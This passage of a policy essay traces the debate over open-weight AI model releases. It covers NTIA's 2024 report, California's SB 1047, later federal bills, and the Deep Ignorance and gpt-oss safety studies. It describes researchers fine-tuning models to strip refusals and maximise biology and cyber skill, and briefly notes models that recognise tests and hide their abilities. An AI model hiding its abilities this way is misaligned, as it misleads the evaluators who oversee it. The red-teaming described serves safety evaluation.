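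OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4, in which people worked alone on one scenario, and reported "at most a mild uplift". Walsh notes that the difference would have been statistically significant without a correction that critics disputed. Neither study found clear evidence of danger or could rule it out. How someone interprets these results therefore depends on whether they think the government must prove harm before restricting release or the developer must prove safety before releasing.

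### NTIA's answer

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use models, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring, finding that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future".

This was a judgement about marginal risk, which NTIA defined more narrowly than the researchers from Stanford and Princeton had. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or smaller models, and additional to the risk from weights already published. The last condition makes sense for a rule about future releases, but evidence for it is very hard to get because researchers mostly study models that have already been released.

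NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities, closed or open, had been developed or released. That may be soon enough for a closed model, which the developer can still change or withdraw, but it is too late for an open one.

Its plan was meant to give the government earlier warning, in three steps:

1. Collect evidence through research, audits and tests, including tests before release for some models, and make audits compulsory where appropriate.
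2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk.
3. Act when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, by restricting access to models or by some other means.

The plan relied on testing closed models for early warning of what open models would later be able to do. Closed models usually acquired new abilities first, and open models matched them months or years later. NTIA called this gap the "policymaking runway". If government testers found that a closed model could help a novice make a weapon, officials would have until open models caught up to decide what to do about them. MIRI had estimated the gap at roughly two years by comparing GPT-3.5 with Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. A shorter gap would give officials less time to act, and they would get no warning if an open model acquired the ability first.

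NTIA stated flatly that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. The RAND experiment is too small to support a claim that strong. A little further on, NTIA wrote more carefully that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available open models.

### One cell of the decision table

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated how the steps might work for one risk, that AI enables more people to make a weapon. It left the real thresholds to specialists. The table's two questions are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help (a doctorate, a master's degree, a bachelor's degree or a serious hobby, or none) and how hard it is to get the materials.

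Suppose experts test a model and find that somebody with a specialised master's degree could use it to make a weapon. The materials come from a specialist supplier that has some paperwork but faces no legal restrictions. The cell for this combination contains "1 or 2", which means the responsible agency would consider either restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model (option 1), or restricting the materials (option 2).

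If the government picks option 2 and regulates the supplier heavily, the same model moves to a neighbouring cell that contains 0, which means doing nothing. The weights can stay public because the weapon-maker can no longer buy the ingredients. The joint letter's signatories had favoured this kind of remedy for biological weapons. But if the model could guide an average person, even heavy regulation of the supplier leaves only option 1, so in that case a test result can lead directly to a limit on weights.

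The table depends on the tests being right. If testers fail to draw out the model's full ability and conclude that only someone with a doctorate could use it, the original cell changes from "1 or 2" to "2", and restricting the weights is no longer an option. The table has no row or column for uncertainty about the result.

### What NTIA accepted

The advocates got the immediate outcome they wanted. NTIA accepted that openness helps competition, research and privacy, and that a government should judge open models by their marginal risk. It agreed that computing power and model size are only rough guides to what a model can do. It also used a version of Hugging Face's argument about research, writing that a ban on publishing weights now would limit how much evidence could be gathered about whether a ban is needed.

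The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* described NTIA's requirement that risks substantially outweigh benefits as a relatively high standard. In effect, NTIA had put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which the advocates had asked for and MIRI had advised against.

But NTIA wanted the government to improve the immature tests and then use the results in decisions about release. It kept licensing and outright bans on publication among the possible responses. It also rejected a careless use of marginal risk, noting that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. NTIA expected openness to increase both the benefits and the risks, whereas the Joint Statement had claimed that public access makes technology safer.

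Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union defended the plan in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024) as more than "wait and see", because it included a call for the government to invest in the staff and infrastructure needed to assess harms. That investment was essential because, as NTIA admitted, the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Until the government could do so, the plan worked much like free release.

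Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* endorsed the whole finding on the evidence, including the half that leaves room for restrictions later.

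## Testing laws and tests of open-weight models, August 2024 to December 2026

Within weeks of NTIA's report, the advocates had to respond to a California bill that went much further than monitoring. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 early in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, with outside auditors checking the work. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

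### The joint letter on SB 1047

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August in a letter that the Open Source Initiative did not sign. The three organisations said they strongly supported effective AI regulation and praised the plan for a public computing cluster, but they wanted significant changes to the bill's basic structure.

One of the three organisations' objections was to the bill's testing requirement. The bill required a developer to name the tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause or enable a critical harm. The requirement also covered derivatives, such as versions fine-tuned by other people. The organisations thought a developer acting in good faith might be unable to comply, and that some of the outcomes would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify".

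The objection about derivatives differs from the one Hugging Face made to NTIA in March, which was that the tests were immature. Immature tests can improve, but even with an excellent test, a developer cannot examine a derivative that somebody else has not yet made.

To support it, the letter compares AI models with word processors, whose makers cannot promise that nobody will use them to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a word processor adds almost nothing to what a kidnapper can already do, whereas the bill was meant for models that might add a great deal. If a model adds little, its developer can use evidence to argue that.

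The letter also criticises the computing threshold that decided which models the bill covered. From 2027 a new state agency could have changed the criteria, and the three organisations wanted the law to require regular updates. They expected start-ups and universities to pass the original threshold soon, and wanted regulators to relax the rules as AI "proves not to cause 'critical harms'". MIRI had wanted regulators to be able to lower the threshold. Who is right depends on whether models just above the old threshold are still dangerous, which only some kind of test can show.

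The bill's supporters thought its demands were modest. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. The wording that the three organisations found too vague also helps the supporters' case, because the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer that had tested carefully might therefore have met the standard without foreseeing every derivative, though nobody could know how a court would read the standard.

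House Science Committee Democrats, who also criticized the bill, cited the Joint Statement of 2023 in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, although the statement's signatories had taken no position on rules of this kind.

The legislature passed the bill on 29 August. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the harm to open source and "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks". Mozilla welcomed many of the legislators' changes. The only remaining problem it described was the agency's power over the computing threshold, and it did not repeat the objection about tests.

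Newsom vetoed the bill in September but agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The three most significant bills that followed, in California, New York and Michigan, would have made large developers publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce risks. This was closer to the reporting framework Hugging Face had recommended in March, although Hugging Face wanted reporting to be voluntary.

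### The Columbia Convening on safety

Two months after the veto, on 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco to work out what the open community could do about safety. The proceedings appeared in 2025 as *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI co-wrote them with others, including people from Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind.

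François, Péran and colleagues (2025) concluded that openness can make AI safer, because outsiders can examine the models and people in different places can adapt the safeguards to their own languages and needs. They also found few safety benchmarks for languages other than English or for models that handle images or sound, and only limited defences for AI agents, which act through other software.

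They went further than Hugging Face on the importance of context, arguing that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use. One of their examples is speech-to-text software that doctors use to record consultations, which researchers found had inserted racial commentary and imaginary treatments into patients' records. A hospital's own trial might catch such errors, which a general test of the underlying model could easily miss.

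This is good advice for a hospital, but like Hugging Face's version of the argument, it does little to help a developer decide whether to publish weights.

The participants focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and set aside highly capable attackers. They did so because they thought the debate about openness had neglected the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which cause many of today's harms. But this focus limits how much proposals such as better content filters can reduce the worst risks, because a hostile user can run a model without the filter.

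François and colleagues relied on an analogy with security software to address deliberate misuse. They quoted the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often obtain them anyway. The analogy is strongest when attackers already have something equivalent, because publication then adds little risk. Two studies published in August 2025 offered new ways to investigate this added, or marginal, risk.

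### Training a model without the dangerous material

The first was *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the harmful knowledge in place, and fine-tuning can recover it, so the researchers tried to keep the model from learning it from the start. Stella Biderman, who had signed the Joint Statement, had the original idea.

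The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A first filter searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats and cleared more than 90% of the documents. In one version, the researchers removed the rest. In another, for part of the training data, a small language model read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

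To find out what the models had learned, the researchers began with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model until it reached about 50% on this test, only a few points more than that method, which requires no knowledge of biology.

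Hugging Face's complaint about misleading benchmarks therefore applied to a test about weapons too. If a regulator had used the public version and blocked every model that scored above a hypothetical cut-off of 40%, it could have blocked one that had learned only to prefer long answers. O'Brien and colleagues fixed much of the problem. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, that scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the options.

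On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities showed no decline. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

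O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good material may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. They did not test how much material an attacker would need.

The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. If the missing information is easy to find online, the user could have read it without the model, so the added risk may be small. The danger is greater if the model can explain or combine material the user would not have understood.

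Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text without making their models reliably harder to misuse, so filtering may do little about harassment, one of the harms that led Hugging Face to limit the use of a model.

The study is good evidence that open research improves safety. The team published its code and models, so others can check the result and build on it. But the study needed only small models, weaker than other open models of their size, and the team withheld "in an abundance of caution" the dangerous documents it had filtered out. The experiment gives no reason to think that this kind of research depends on publishing the most capable weights.

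### OpenAI tests a model before publishing it

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in the same month. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

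On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models were about equal. With web browsing, the altered model scored 3 to 5 points higher on these tests than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model.

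The fine-tuning barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

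A capability evaluation had thus helped justify an open release. If OpenAI had considered such tests too immature to use, it would have had less reason to think the release was safe. It also weighed the results alongside other considerations, such as the available safeguards and how someone might misuse the model, much as Hugging Face had recommended.

The study also weakens the objection about derivatives in the letter on SB 1047. A developer cannot test every model others will make from its weights, but it can make a harmful version itself and test that. This answers the objection only partly, because the study covers two fields and one kind of attacker, using 2025 methods. Such testing is also expensive. OpenAI used its own training systems, which a non-profit like EleutherAI does not have, so a law requiring the same work from everyone would favour large companies. A government could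 avoid this by paying for the tests or by requiring them only for the most capable models.

### How good the tests had become

By August 2025, testers had remedies for some of the faults that Hugging Face had listed. To prevent contamination, OpenAI had biologists write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that could not be found online. They then wrote questions about what might go wrong. Twelve experts with doctorates also took the test, which provided a baseline for the models' scores. In the cybersecurity tests, the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

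The study had other faults. Wallace and colleagues warn that some results are uncertain by several percentage points and that the ranking of the models changes from test to test. They fine-tuned their own model but not the competing open ones, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI was also testing its own product against a danger level it had defined itself, a problem that SecureBio's involvement reduces but does not remove.

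A further weakness of the comparison with o3 is that it cannot show gpt-oss was acceptable if OpenAI had misjudged o3. By then the company was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model gave significant help with weapons. Both companies could release a model they were unsure about with monitoring and filters. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on such protections, so an unclear result leaves it with a harder choice.

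Neither study measured actual harm. The questions are mostly harmless stand-ins, and a person who has the right answers may still fail in the laboratory. Wallace and colleagues argue that a low score is informative in cybersecurity, because a model that cannot break into a simple simulated network probably cannot attack a real one by itself. A high score, they argue, would not prove that a model could attack a real network. MIRI, by contrast, argued in 2024 that a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Fine-tuning a model to perform as well as possible makes that explanation less likely.

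Tampering with a model may also help testers when the model recognises a test and hides what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues cite several works arguing that if an ability does not appear after many kinds of tampering, the model probably lacks it. They add that their own attacks show only the minimum a determined person could achieve.

Wallace and colleagues also identify a danger in judging each release by marginal risk alone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a biology test that is accurate to within 5 points, and each new release scores 3 points more than the one before. No release is clearly more dangerous than the last, yet after ten of them the best open model scores 70. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well, and expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

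### Federal bills in 2026

Federal policy at first moved towards openness, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose cyber capabilities Bullock (2026) calls unprecedented in *Congress Should Do Something*. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had found that no model could get through a simple simulated network unaided. After the announcement, officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI changed their position.

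In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because of what it would do to state laws. The core of the draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. By September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

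Three bills were under consideration in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much depends on it.

| Bill | Who tests | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
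| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

If the law treats publishing weights as a release, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would create evaluation-based limits. They would also be stricter than SB 1047, whose supporters had stressed that it required no licence. Surman's 2023 warning about gatekeepers applies directly to the MONITOR Act, though its strength depends on how many developers would need approval.

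The bills address some of the advocates' earlier complaints. Hugging Face had objected to developers testing their own models, and all three bills assign the testing to someone else. In the letter on SB 1047, advocates had objected that developers would have to decide for themselves which results were good enough. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standard. But a government can choose a bad test as easily as a company can, and the 46% score on WMDP-Bio shows that even a widely used test may measure the wrong thing.

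The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If the rule covered copies that strangers run, a developer of open weights would be responsible for behaviour it could not see or prevent. The three organisations made a similar complaint in 2024.

Timing may matter as much as the quality of the tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind closed ones, much less than MIRI's estimate of two years. If that gap holds, open models with abilities like those of Mythos should appear between October 2026 and April 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but an order cannot recall weights already published. A US law also might not stop foreign developers. The three open-weight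 models that OpenAI used for comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all came from China.
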